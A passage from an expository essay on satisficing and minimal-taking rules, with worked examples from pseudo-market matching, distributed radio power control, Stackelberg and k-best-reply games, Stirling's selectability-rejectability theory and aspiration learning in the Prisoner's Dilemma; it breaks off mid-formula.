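*Computational Hardness of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example from Hylland and Zeckhauser with three people and three places. Two people value the places at 100, 10 and 0, and the third values them at 100, 80 and 0. All three rank the places in the same order, so a procedure that uses only rankings and treats people equally would give each person a one-third chance of each place, with expected values of about 36.7, 36.7 and 60. In the market, at prices of 2, 1 and 0, the first two people each buy a half chance of the best place and get a half chance of the worst place for free, while the third buys the middle place outright. All three expected values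 rise, to 50, 50 and 80.

Someone who can afford her favourite place with certainty is satiated and may have money left. Vazirani and Yannakakis (2020), in *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets*, note that participants need not spend their whole budget. But the money is worthless outside the market, so they have no selfish reason to save it.

Suppose there are two places, one costing 2 and the other free. Nora is equally happy with either, while Omar wants only the first. Omar spends his whole budget on a half chance of the first place and takes a half chance of the second for free. Nora might do the same. Demand then equals supply, and neither can do better within the budget. But Nora could take the free place for certain and leave the first to Omar.

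The remedy is to require everyone to buy the cheapest of her best affordable lotteries. Nora then takes the free place. Omar can't afford a certainty of the first place at a price of 2, so its price falls to 1 and he buys it outright. The proof that this rule makes every equilibrium efficient follows the same pattern as the first welfare theorem:

1. Suppose another complete assignment makes somebody better off than in equilibrium and nobody worse off.
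2. Anyone who is better off must have a lottery that costs more than her budget, because otherwise she would have bought it. Her new lottery therefore costs more than her old one.
3. Anyone who is equally well off must have a lottery that costs at least as much as her old one. If it were cheaper, the rule would have required her to buy it in the first place.
4. The new assignment must therefore cost more in total than the old one. But both assign every place exactly once, so both cost the sum of all the prices, which is a contradiction.

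The third step fails without the cheapest-lottery rule. When Nora and Omar split both places, their lotteries cost 1 each. After the improvement, Nora's costs 0 and Omar's, now a certainty, costs 2, so the total is still 2.

This condition is easy to overlook. Vazirani and Yannakakis leave it out of their definition and infer efficiency from the well-known result that market equilibria are efficient. Their definition would allow Nora and Omar's inefficient split, so their efficiency claim needs the condition. Chen and colleagues point out in a footnote that efficiency depends on requiring the cheapest choice, and that Hylland and Zeckhauser required it, as did Vazirani and Yannakakis (2021) in a later version. McLennan reports that Budish, Che, Kojima and Milgrom found the same requirement in a market for university courses.

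Buying the cheapest acceptable lottery is an example of the minimalistic rule, with n as the cost at market prices. In earlier examples the rule sometimes wasted the surplus because n measured only what the agent took for itself. Prices are a better measure because they reflect how much other people want each place. Nora doesn't need to know that Omar exists, only that one of two equally good places is free.

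### When prices and budgets are not enough

The market for places needs no further transfer because everyone starts with money. Braverman and colleagues discuss another of Hylland and Zeckhauser's examples, in which people start with shares of the places instead of money. Suppose three people are to be assigned one morning slot and two evening slots. Each owns a one-third chance of the morning slot and a two-thirds chance of an evening slot. Two prefer the morning and the third prefers the evening.

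An efficient equilibrium would give the third person an evening slot and each of the others half a chance of the morning. If the morning costs more than the evening, the two morning people can't afford their half chances by selling their shares. If the evening costs more, the third person can't afford a full evening slot. If the prices are equal, both morning people try to buy the whole morning slot. So there is no competitive equilibrium.

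Dividends solve the problem. At a price of 2 for the morning and 0 for the evening, everyone's shares are worth 2/3. The evening person spends nothing, so her 2/3 is split equally between the other two. Each of them then has 1 unit, which buys a half chance of the morning slot. Hylland and Zeckhauser's original scheme would have given them the same budget.

Dividends can fail when nobody is fully satiated. Braverman and colleagues describe a market in goods X, Y and Z. The first two people each own half of X and half of Y, and both value X most. The third owns all of Z and wants only Y. The second person likes Z slightly more than Y, so she and the third person would both gain if she traded her half of Y for half of Z. No single list of prices supports this trade, because Z would have to be cheaper than Y. The second person would then have money left over and would use it to bid for more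 X than there is.

They solve this by pricing goods in more than one currency, each infinitely more valuable than the next. X has a price in the first currency and Y only in the second. The second person still wants more X, but her spare money in the second currency can't buy any. That money goes to the third person, who uses it to buy half of Y. Braverman and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind, with a suitable cheapest-bundle condition, exists in every market for places in which people start with shares. An agent can therefore have surplus money in one currency while still wanting more of a good that currency can't buy.

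In *Constrained Pseudo-market Equilibrium (2019)*, each person's income instead comes partly from outside money and partly from what she owns. This rule can move goods even when nobody is satiated. If two people want the same good and own unequal shares of it, increasing the part of income that comes from outside money moves them towards equal division. McLennan's rule would leave their shares unchanged, because it only redistributes income that someone has left unspent.

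Finding the right prices can also be hard. Chen and colleagues proved that approximating an equilibrium of the Hylland–Zeckhauser market is PPAD-hard, even when nobody uses more than four different values for the places. A PPAD problem always has a solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one efficiently in every case. However, Vazirani and Yannakakis found a fast method for cases where each person uses only two values. Simon's satisficer fits this case because it sorts places into satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

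The method first checks whether everyone can have an acceptable place. If so, every price is zero. If not, it separates the scarce places from the rest and gives a free place to anyone who would accept one. Suppose two people accept only the first of three places, while a third person accepts the first or the second. The third person gets the second place for free, and the other two each get a half chance of the first place, at a price of 2. If the third person had also bought a share of the first place, the other two might each have had only a one-third chance of getting it.

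### Radio links that use the least power

Radio transmitters that share a channel face a similar problem without prices. Each link consists of a transmitter and a receiver. More power makes a link's own signal clearer, but adds interference for everybody else. If pᵢ is link i's power, gᵢᵢ the strength with which its own signal arrives, gᵢⱼ the strength with which it picks up link j and νᵢ the background noise, its signal quality is

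Γᵢ = gᵢᵢpᵢ / (Σⱼ≠ᵢ gᵢⱼpⱼ + νᵢ).

Each link has a target γᵢ for this ratio, which serves as its aspiration level. In 1993, Foschini and Miljanic published a procedure for meeting these targets. In its step-by-step form, each link repeatedly multiplies its power by the target divided by the quality it has achieved:

new pᵢ = pᵢ × γᵢ / Γᵢ.

Each link raises its power when it is below its target and lowers its power when it is above. According to *A Convex Characterization of Robust Stability (2015)*, each transmitter needs only measurements from its own receiver, and the process converges if some set of powers can meet all the targets.

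Take two links with a direct gain of 1, a cross gain of 0.2, noise of 0.1 and a target of 2. If both transmit at power 1, each has a quality of 1/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 3.33, so both targets are already met. A bare satisficer could stop there. Foschini and Miljanic's rule instead lowers both powers to 2 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.6. This also reduces the interference, so in the next round each link needs only 2 × (0.12 + 0.1) = 0.44. The next two values are 0.376 and 0.3504. The powers approach the solution of

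p = 2(0.2p + 0.1),

which is 1/3. At that level both links have a quality of exactly 2.

No other pair of powers meets both targets with less power for either link. From any pair that meets them, the rule can only lower the powers or leave them unchanged. Lower powers mean less interference, so both targets are still met after each step. The powers therefore keep falling until they settle at (1/3, 1/3), the only pair that the rule leaves unchanged. Since they never rose, both must have been at least 1/3 at the start.

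In 1995, Yates extended the result to a broader class of problems. *Contractive Interference Functions and Rates of Convergence of Distributed Power Control Laws (2012)* lists the three properties he required of the function that gives the power each link needs. That power must always be positive, and it must not fall when other powers rise. If all powers rise by some factor, it must rise by a smaller factor, as it does here because the background noise stays the same. These properties don't guarantee that a solution exists. A link that needs 2p + 1 when its current power is p satisfies all three, but its power grows forever. Even when a solution exists, the powers may approach it very slowly.

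If each link instead maximized its own signal quality, it would transmit at the highest power its equipment allows, because a link's quality always rises with its own power. With a limit of 1, both links would have a quality of 3.33 and use three times as much power as they need for a quality of 2. Using less power also saves a transmitter's own battery, so taking less does not require any concern for others here.

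Raising the target from 2 to 4 increases the minimum power from 1/3 to 2, and at a target of 5 or more, no pair of powers is sufficient. With a target of 6, two links that start at power 1 and follow the same rule as before go to 1.8, then 2.76, then 3.912. Their powers keep rising because each link increases its own to offset the other's interference.

### When taking the least is enough

A third identical link can join the first two if each link's target quality is still 2. The minimum power rises to 1 for all three, and each gets a quality of 1/(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 2. A link that lowers its power automatically reduces the interference its neighbours receive, so the first two links don't have to find the third or decide how much it should get.

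Even with this restraint, four links can't all reach a quality of 2. At equal power, their quality stays below 1/0.6, or about 1.67, however high the power. They could all have 1.5, at a power of 1.5 each, or one could leave the channel so that the other three can have 2. Either way, at least one link has to accept less than its aspiration level, which the minimalistic rule never requires.

The bread market has the opposite problem, because there is enough for A but B has no way to get the rest. If the loaves were in a common store, A could take four and B could take the other six, without any dividend. If A owns the store and sells the bread, B needs an income or a gift. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's market, Omar already has the money to buy what Nora leaves.

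So taking the least is enough when everyone's needs can be met together and others can use what remains, either freely or by buying it with money they already have. If they can't, someone must also transfer income or goods to them. A satiated owner could hand over the six loaves, as the benevolent rule requires. Dividends achieve the same result when the owner takes only what it needs but doesn't know or care who gets the rest.

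## One-off games: how a satisfied player's choice affects others

A satiated owner in the bread market is indifferent between keeping its spare loaves and giving them away. If another player has to act before learning the owner's choice, that player's best move depends on which choice it expects. Economists study such situations as Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and responds.

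### When the follower doesn't mind

Suppose a farmer can build a pump on the edge of her land. Once it is running, her neighbour has all the water he needs, which is worth 4 to him whether or not he lets her lay a pipe across his land. The farmer gets 8 if he allows the pipe and 0 if he refuses. Without the pump, she gets 3 and he gets 1. The table lists the farmer's payoff first.

| | Neighbour allows the pipe | Neighbour refuses |
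|---|---|---|
| Farmer builds | 8, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Farmer doesn't build | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |

If the neighbour breaks ties in the farmer's favour, she should build and get 8. If he breaks them against her, she should settle for 3 by not building. Game theorists call the first outcome a strong Stackelberg equilibrium and the second a weak one. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) credits the distinction to Leitmann and the names to Breton and colleagues. The strong version is the benevolent rule applied only to ties.

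The neighbour's own payoff depends on how the farmer expects him to break the tie. If she expects a refusal, she doesn't build, and he gets 1 instead of 4. Under the bare satisficing rule he might do either, so she should build only if she thinks the chance of permission is above 3/8. Under the minimalistic rule, with n as effort, he refuses if signing the permission takes more effort than ignoring the request. He can be sure of getting his water only if she knows he is benevolent.

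*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) similarly considers it reasonable to assume that a single indifferent follower would choose the option the leader prefers. It does not consider this reasonable for several followers, because they have to reach an equilibrium among themselves, and they may all prefer a different equilibrium to the one that is best for the leader. The leader should then plan for the equilibrium that would be worst for it among those the followers might reach.

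Most research on these games still assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, partly because a leader can often make the follower strictly prefer the reply the leader wants. Pita and colleagues give this example, again with the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both move at once, the leader plays a, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower then plays c, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to b first, the follower plays d and the leader gets 3. The leader can do better still by committing to a random mixture. If it plays a with probability p, the follower expects p from c and 2(1 − p) from d, which are equal when p is 2/3. The leader then expects about 3.67 if the follower chooses d, but about 1.67 if it chooses c.

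The leader can avoid relying on goodwill by lowering p to 0.66. The follower then gets 0.68 from d and 0.66 from c, so it chooses d, and the leader gets 3.66. This game has no weak equilibrium, because the leader always gains by moving p a little closer to 2/3 but loses 2 if p reaches 2/3.

The farmer can't steer her neighbour like this. Whether or not she builds, he gets the same payoff from allowing the pipe as from refusing it, so no mixture of building and not building gives him a reason to allow it. She would have to offer him something else he wants, which she can't do if he is fully satiated, like the owner of the bread.

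### Followers who accept nearly the best

A follower may also be content with a reply that is slightly worse than its best. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, suppose that it may choose any action whose payoff falls short of its best by less than δ. If the leader commits to strategy x and the follower's payoff from action j is u(x, j), the follower may choose any j for which

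u(x, j) > max u(x, j′) − δ.

The leader assumes that the follower will choose whichever of these nearly tied actions is worst for the leader, and picks its strategy x accordingly. In effect, the follower has an aspiration level that changes with the leader's strategy.

In Pita and colleagues' example, playing a with probability 0.66 is now risky. If δ is 0.5, the follower may choose c, since it loses only 0.02 by doing so, and the leader then gets 1.66. To rule out c, the leader must make d better for the follower than c by at least 0.5. This requires 2(1 − p) − p ≥ 0.5, so p can be at most 0.5, which gives the leader 3.5. For any δ up to 2, the most the leader can guarantee itself is (11 − δ)/3, and the follower gets 2(1 + δ)/3. The follower gains from being easier to satisfy, because the leader has to make d better than c by a larger margin.

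Gan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind always exists when δ is positive, whereas a close variant used by Pita and colleagues may not have one. They also prove that, under a mild condition, the leader's payoff approaches its value in the strong equilibrium as δ approaches zero, so small departures from maximising do little harm. In the example, (11 − δ)/3 approaches 3.67. But the farmer's game doesn't meet the condition. Her neighbour is exactly indifferent and she can't steer him, so he may refuse however small δ is, and the most she can guarantee herself remains 3 instead of approaching 8.

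The leader's plan is also harder to compute when the follower is tolerant. Efficient methods can find a strong equilibrium when the leader knows both players' payoffs, but Gan and colleagues show that approximating the robust equilibrium to high accuracy is NP-hard for any fixed positive δ.

Pita and colleagues tested robust planning on 218 people, who played 2,960 games based on security patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. The participants played attackers facing patrol strategies computed by different methods. The most successful method allowed for attackers who choose imprecisely and misjudge probabilities. It earned significantly more than a method that assumed attackers would choose perfectly, and that method sometimes did worse than simple baselines. The attackers chose imperfectly because their reasoning and observation were limited, not because they were content with less.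 The experiment therefore supports leaving a margin for error, but doesn't show how satisfied people break ties.

### Playing one of the k best replies

When players choose at the same time, each can accept less than the best. In *Satisficing Equilibrium*, Pradelski and Tarbush (2026) propose an equilibrium in which each player's action is one of its top k replies to the others' actions, where k can differ between players. If k is 1 for everybody, this is a pure Nash equilibrium, in which every player makes its best reply and nobody randomises. A player whose k is 2 may also settle for its second-best reply.

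Pradelski and Tarbush illustrate this with the 11–20 game, which Arad and Rubinstein devised in 2012. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The best reply is to undercut the other player by one, unless they request 11, in which case the best reply is 20. The game has no pure Nash equilibrium because, for any pair of requests, at least one player can gain by changing theirs.

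With k = 2 for both players, the equilibria are (20,20), (19,20) and (20,19). The best reply to 20 is 19, which pays 39, and the second best is 20, which pays 20. The best reply to 19 is 18, which pays 38, and the second best is again 20, which pays 20. These three pairs happen to be the only ones in which both players receive at least 20, so an ordinary aspiration level of 20 gives the same result.

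The players' restraint has different effects in these equilibria. At (20,20), either player could switch to 19 and gain 19 shekels without taking anything from the other, so the restraint wastes the surplus. At (19,20), the player requesting 20 could switch to 18 and gain 18 shekels, but the other would then lose the 20-shekel bonus and fall from 39 to 19.

In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, people tended to request high amounts, consistent with values of k up to 4. Defining "good enough" by the shortfall in shekels instead of by the rank of a reply would predict the opposite. If each player accepts any request within a fixed amount of its best payoff, no equilibrium exists until that amount reaches 8 shekels, and from 8 up to 18 the equilibria consist of low requests.

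When satisficing is defined by ranking replies and the second-best reply is very poor, a player can count as satisficing with a result few people would call good enough. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each request between $2 and $11. If their requests are equal, each receives that amount. Otherwise, both get the lower amount, plus $2 for the player who requested less and minus $2 for the other. One of the equilibria with k = 2 is (2,4), where the second player receives nothing but still counts as satisficing because only a request of $2 would have paid more.

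### Does settling for less help everyone?

Pradelski and Tarbush conclude that relaxing optimisation can raise or lower welfare compared with Nash equilibrium. It can raise welfare in the Traveler's Dilemma. If both players request $11, each could gain $1 by undercutting the other. Two maximisers keep undercutting until they reach the only pure Nash equilibrium, at $2 each, but with k = 2 both can stay at $11.

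A game in which tolerance hurts everyone is just as easy to construct. Suppose two players each contribute 1, 2 or 3 to a project at no cost to themselves, and each receives the total. Maximisers contribute 3 and get 6 each. If both settle for their second-best reply, they contribute 2 and get only 4 each. Settling for less than the best reply helps others when the best reply would have harmed them, as undercutting does, and harms them when the best reply would have benefited them.

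Tolerance more reliably helps make stable outcomes possible. Pradelski and Tarbush show that nearly all games have an equilibrium in which one player makes a best or second-best reply (k = 2) and all the others make their best replies. The fraction of games without such an equilibrium shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. By comparison, only about 63 per cent of games have a pure Nash equilibrium.

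The proof uses games in which each player's preferences are random. Such games have one pure Nash equilibrium on average, regardless of the number of players and actions. With many players, the number of equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of at least one is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. Allowing any one of n players to use its second-best reply raises the average by one for each player, to n + 1, and lowers the chance of having no equilibrium to about e^−(n+1).

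However, the tolerant player can't be chosen in advance. If only one named player may use its second-best reply, large games have two equilibria on average, and about 86 per cent have at least one. Randomly drawn preferences lack the structure of real conflicts, so these percentages don't measure how often tolerance resolves disputes between firms or people.

Pradelski and Tarbush prove that an equilibrium exists when the players' interests are nearly aligned. In one example, each firm prefers a production process whose inputs are less in demand. If firms care only about this, a pure Nash equilibrium exists. If each firm also mildly prefers to use the same process as a particular competitor, a pure Nash equilibrium may not exist, but there is always an equilibrium with k = 2 for every firm.

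By design, the theory doesn't specify why a player settles for its second-best reply. A player with ten actions who examines only nine and picks the best of those will always choose one of its top two. Pradelski and Tarbush also cite Amartya Sen's observation that someone may take the second best to avoid looking greedy. An observer who sees only the choice can't tell which reason led to it.

### Stirling's benefits and costs

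Wynn Stirling, an electrical engineer at Brigham Young University, has developed a different theory with colleagues. In *Satisficing Equilibria*, Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002) object that Simon's aspiration levels are arbitrary. A level that is too low sacrifices performance needlessly, and one that is too high rules out every option. Stirling and his coauthors propose comparing each option's benefits with its costs instead.

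An option's selectability, S, measures how well it serves the agent's goal. Its rejectability, R, measures the resources it uses or the harm it does. Each measure is scaled to add up to 1 over all the options, and an option is good enough if

S ≥ qR,

where q is usually 1. Raising q rules out more options. A further condition removes any option if another offers more benefit at no extra cost, or the same benefit at a lower cost.

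Stirling and Moon (2001) note in *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation* that an action's costs may fall on other agents. We can therefore apply the test to the six options used throughout, basing selectability on the agent's own payoff and rejectability on how far the other agent's payoff falls short of 9, the most that agent could get.

| Option | Selectability | Rejectability | Good enough at q = 1? |
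|---|---|---|---|
| (10,0) | 0.294 | 0.321 | no |
| (7,3) | 0.206 | 0.214 | no |
| (6,8) | 0.176 | 0.036 | yes |
| (4,6) | 0.118 | 0.107 | yes |
| (4,0) | 0.118 | 0.321 | no |
| (3,9) | 0.088 | 0 | yes |

The further condition removes (4,6) because (6,8) is better for both agents. That leaves (6,8) and (3,9), so the agent needs another criterion to choose between them. If q falls to 0.9, (10,0) and (7,3) pass as well, so the agent may keep everything.

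Stirling and colleagues call the comparison intrinsic because it weighs an option's own good and bad points instead of ranking it against other options. But the scaling makes the result depend on the other options too. If (4,0) is no longer available, the selectability of (4,6) becomes 4/30, or 0.133, and its rejectability becomes 3/19, or 0.158. It now fails the test, although nothing about it has changed and (4,0) wasn't good enough even when it was available.

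### Giving way in the Ultimatum game

The theory was designed mainly for several agents whose standards depend on one another's. In the Ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of some money. The proposer keeps the rest if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents* (Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby, 2008) uses a simplified version where the offer is either high (at most half) or low. When both players want only money, the standard prediction is that the proposer makes a low offer and the responder accepts it.

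Archibald and colleagues describe the proposer by its greed, τ, and the responder by its indignation at low offers, written here as η. Both lie between 0 and 1. For the proposer, a high offer has selectability 1 − τ and rejectability τ(1 − η). It is good enough at q = 1 when

1 − τ ≥ τ(1 − η), or τ ≤ 1/(2 − η).

The responder favours accepting if the proposer favours a high offer, but favours refusing with weight η if the proposer favours a low one. Averaging over the proposer's leanings gives acceptance a selectability of 1 − τη and a rejectability of τη, so accepting is good enough when τη is at most one half. The table fixes the proposer's greed at 0.6 and lists selectability first in each pair, then rejectability.

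| Indignation | High offer | Low offer | Accepting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40, 0.48 | 0.60, 0.52 | 0.88, 0.12 | low offer, accepted |
| 0.6 | 0.40, 0.24 | 0.60, 0.76 | 0.64, 0.36 | high offer, accepted |
| 0.9 | 0.40, 0.06 | 0.60, 0.94 | 0.46, 0.54 | no agreement |

The proposer is equally greedy in every row, and its selectability gives no weight to the responder's money. The proposer concedes at an indignation of 0.6 because the responder's attitude changes how costly the two offers seem.

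In the last row, the proposer is ready to make a high offer, but the responder is ready to refuse it because it is reacting to the proposer's greed rather than to the offer itself. Archibald and colleagues also apply the test to pairs of actions, treating the two players as a group. When the offer is high, only the pair with acceptance passes. No pair is good enough for the group and for both players, so the players are at an impasse.

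They can resolve it by negotiating over q. If the responder lowers its own q to 0.85, accepting becomes good enough, since 0.46 is just above 0.85 × 0.54, and the players can agree on the high offer. Stirling and Moon prove that any option that is good enough for one player belongs to at least one combination that is good enough for the group, provided they use the same q, so every player has something to bargain with. There may still be no combination that suits every player individually, but one always appears if they lower q far enough. Each player can set a limit below which it won't lower q, which Stirling and Moon describe as a "controlled amount of altruism".

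Archibald and colleagues distinguish conditional altruism from categorical altruism, in which an agent always gives up its own interests. A conditional altruist gives them up only if the other agent wants to take advantage of the offer. For example, a host who prefers meat might be willing to cook fish for a guest who wants fish. If the guest's selectability for fish is 0.9, the host's is also 0.9. If the guest's is only 0.1, the host's is also 0.1, and the host cooks meat.

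In another simulation, teams of agents had to explore a network of points while staying in radio contact. The agents lowered their individual values of q until they found a combination of moves acceptable to each of them and to the team. In one run, an agent went back to an area the team had already explored to relay messages between the other two, although nobody had programmed it to act as a relay. But the team's test ruled out any moves that broke contact, so the agent's sacrifice followed from that requirement and doesn't show that it valued the others' success.

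### Satisficing or social preferences?

Economists usually explain such behaviour by adding concern for others to the utility function and still assuming that people maximise it. Fehr and Schmidt, for instance, reduce a player's utility when payoffs are unequal. Archibald and colleagues object that this changes the game, and quote Sen's complaint that one can define a person's interests so broadly that he promotes them whatever he does. A similar complaint applies to their own theory, since they choose the values of greed and indignation. They don't claim that the model represents actual human behaviour.

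Their test can also contain a fixed altruistic weight without appearing to. In the six-option example, S ≥ R is the same condition as

u + 1.21v ≥ 10.93,

where u is the agent's own payoff and v the other's. The 1.21 comes from the scaling, since the agent's own payoffs add up to 34 and the other agent's shortfalls add up to 28. The agent is therefore satisficing, but its aspiration level applies to a weighted sum of both payoffs. Stirling and Moon themselves show that whenever any option is good enough, the option that maximises S − qR is among them.

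An altruist who gives others' payoffs a fixed weight can still take into account how much they want something. For example, a host who prefers meat, but maximises her own enjoyment plus half of her guest's, will cook fish for a guest who loves it and meat for one who hardly cares. This conditional altruism requires only that the payoff reflect how much the guest wants the fish.

A fixed positive weight on the proposer's payoff can't explain the indignant responder, though. Accepting even a low offer gives both players more than refusing, so a responder with that weight would accept. It would refuse only if its attitude toward the proposer depended on how the proposer treats it or on what the proposer wants. Stirling and Felin (2016) develop this idea of socially conditioned preferences further in *Satisficing, preferences, and social interaction*. Such preferences don't require satisficing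 either, since Archibald and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have added reciprocal kindness to ordinary utility functions.

The Ultimatum model also doesn't distinguish a kind proposer from a cautious one. Archibald and colleagues say a proposer may restrain its greed out of benevolence, dislike of inequality or fear of refusal, and that the precise motive isn't important for their purposes. But the motive matters if the responder loses the power to refuse, because a proposer who was only cautious would then keep the money.

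If the only options are (10,0) and (4,0), Stirling's theory rules out (4,0), because both options affect the other agent equally and (10,0) offers more benefit. The agent therefore takes 10. It gives up a gain when that gain would harm others too much, but never simply because it already has enough.

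## Repeated games: when satisficers learn to cooperate

In Stirling's theory, a player's standards depend on what the other player wants. Two agents that play the same game with each other many times can come to cooperate while knowing much less. Each needs to know only its own payoff and its own aspiration level. If its last action paid at least that level, it repeats the action. If not, it switches, either always or with some probability. After each round, the level moves towards the latest payoff:

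new level = (1 − h) × old level + h × payoff,

where h, between 0 and 1, is the speed of adjustment. This is aspiration learning. It combines Simon's moving aspiration level with a learning rule that the psychologists Bush and Mosteller published in 1955.

### Six rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (Tanabe and Masuda, 2018) uses a version in which each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two maximisers who play once both defect.

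Suppose two aspiration learners start with levels of 3, adjust them with h = 0.1 and always switch when dissatisfied. Both begin by defecting, and in round 4 player 1 defects by mistake. The table lists player 1 first.

| Round | Actions | Levels | Payoffs | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defect, defect | 3.00, 3.00 | 2, 2 | both switch |
| 2 | cooperate, cooperate | 2.90, 2.90 | 4, 4 | both stay |
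| 3 | cooperate, cooperate | 3.01, 3.01 | 4, 4 | both would stay, but player 1 slips |
| 4 | defect, cooperate | 3.11, 3.11 | 5, 0 | player 1 stays, player 2 switches |
| 5 | defect, defect | 3.30, 2.80 | 2, 2 | both switch |
| 6 | cooperate, cooperate | 3.17, 2.72 | 4, 4 | both stay |

Player 1's mistaken defection raises its payoff, so it defects again. Player 2's payoff has dropped to 0, so it switches to defection in the same round. Both players then receive 2 and return to cooperation. This looks like retaliation followed by forgiveness, although player 2 was reacting to its own payoff and may not know that player 1 defected.

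Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games*, describe the same sequence and compare it to a trigger strategy, in which a player deliberately answers one defection with another. They point out that the sequence depends on players meeting the same partner again. If they met a stranger each round, player 2 would react against somebody else, and player 1 could keep profiting from defection.

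In round 3 each player gets 4 with an aspiration level of 3.01, a surplus of almost 1, and repeats its previous action. Both are following the bare satisficing rule with this habit added, so neither is being generous. If cooperation continues, both aspiration levels rise towards 4 and the surplus disappears.

### Levels that start too low

Tanabe and Masuda sort players with fixed aspiration levels into five types. The table shows what happens when two players of the same type start by defecting, always switch when dissatisfied, and make no mistakes.

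| Aspiration level | When the player switches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | never | mutual defection |
| above 0, up to 2 | after getting 0 | mutual defection |
| above 2, up to 4 | after getting 0 or 2 | mutual cooperation from round 2 |
| above 4, up to 5 | after anything except 5 | both alternate between defecting and cooperating |
| above 5 | always | both alternate between defecting and cooperating |

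If aspiration levels can move, those that start too high come down. Two players with levels of 6 alternate between payoffs of 2 and 4, so their levels drift towards 3. Once the levels are no higher than 4, the next round of mutual cooperation satisfies both players and they keep cooperating. Levels that start too low aren't corrected in this way. Two players with levels of 1 defect, get 2 and are satisfied. Their levels rise to 2 and stop, although each player could have had 4.

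A single mistake can move both players from defection to cooperation. Suppose both aspiration levels have reached 2 and player 1 cooperates by mistake. With h = 0.1, the payoffs of 0 and 5 move the levels to 1.8 and 2.3. Player 1 goes back to defecting. Both then get 2, which satisfies player 1 but not player 2, so player 2 tries cooperating and gets 0 while player 1 gets 5. The levels are now about 2.14 and 2.04. In the next round both players defect and get 2, which is below both levels, so both switch to cooperation.

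If h is 0.2, the same accident fails. By the time both players defect again, player 2's level has fallen to about 1.98, so a payoff of 2 contents it and only player 1 switches. Tanabe and Masuda derive the general condition. If T is the payoff for defecting alone, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone, the accident leads to cooperation when

(P − S)/(T − P) < (1 − h)².

With the payoffs used here, h must be below about 0.184. A player that adjusts faster forgets too quickly that it once had more than 2.

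They also simulated populations of 500 players in which every pair played 200 rounds and players tended to copy the starting aspiration levels and adjustment speeds of those who had earned more. When levels could adjust, a population of defectors could evolve towards cooperation under a wide range of conditions. When levels were fixed, a population with aspiration levels between 0 and 2 can resist newcomers, even though its members earn half of what they could.

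### What the theorems require

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving aspirations and cooperation*, analysed two satisficers who repeatedly play a game with two actions each. Their results cover the Prisoner's Dilemma and games of coordination and common interest. A player switches actions only if its payoff falls short of its aspiration level, with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. Aspiration levels follow past payoffs but occasionally jump at random. If levels adjust slowly enough and the jumps are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time. The jumps serve the same purpose as the accident in the earlier example, so the players don't have to start with high levels.

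High starting aspiration levels matter more in Pazgal's *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games* (1998), which studies games where one outcome is better for both players than any other. The same condition defines games with "common interests" in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't qualify, because a player who defects alone gets more than it would from mutual cooperation. Pazgal proved that satisficers reach the best outcome with probability close to 1 if their starting levels are high enough and they make certain kinds of random mistakes. His simulations suggest that the exact kind of mistake matters little.

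Low aspirations can leave players worse off even when their interests don't conflict. Suppose two firms get 5 each if both adopt one standard, 3 each if both adopt another, and nothing if they differ. If both aspire to 2 and happen to adopt the worse standard, they are satisfied and stop looking. Each then gets 2 less than it could have, and neither gains from the other's low aspiration.

Bendor and colleagues instead hold each player's aspiration level fixed during play, but require it to equal the player's long-run average payoff. A player becomes more likely to repeat an action after a satisfactory payoff, and may switch to any other action after an unsatisfactory one. Players adapt slowly, so one bad payoff doesn't immediately rule out an action they had favoured.

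This kind of consistency requirement is too weak without random changes. If two players always defect and aspire to exactly 2, their payoffs match their aspirations forever. Bendor and colleagues therefore assume each player occasionally forgets its experience and starts afresh, and they study what happens as this becomes extremely rare. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma always remains a possible long-run outcome. More generally, players can reach an efficient outcome in which each keeps to one action, as long as each gets at least what it could secure alone. Some games have several possible long-run outcomes, and which one the players reach can depend on their history.

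Bendor and colleagues' analysis of fixed aspiration levels without random changes shows that one player's low level can harm the other. Suppose player 1 aspires to 1 and player 2 to 3 in the same Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation would satisfy both. But if player 1 defects, it gets 5 or 2, either of which satisfies it, while player 2 gets 0 or 2 and is dissatisfied. They prove that play must end either in actions that satisfy both players or in one player repeating an action that always satisfies it and never satisfies the other. Player 1 may therefore defect forever while player 2 keeps changing its action without ever being satisfied. The requirement that levels match average payoffs excludes this case, since player 2 can't average more than 2 against a constant defector.

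Cho and Matsui (2005), in *Learning aspiration in repeated games*, set the aspiration level to the plain average of all past payoffs. The level therefore adjusts more slowly as the game goes on. After 99 rounds, the next payoff moves it by only a hundredth of the difference between that payoff and the current level.

### Coming down from high demands

These proofs mostly concern two players with few actions. Computer scientists at Brigham Young University adapted the rule of Karandikar and colleagues to larger games. Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, consider N players who each have M units to divide between a private goal and a common one. If player i contributes uᵢ, its payoff is

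(average contribution − k uᵢ) / (M(1 − k)),

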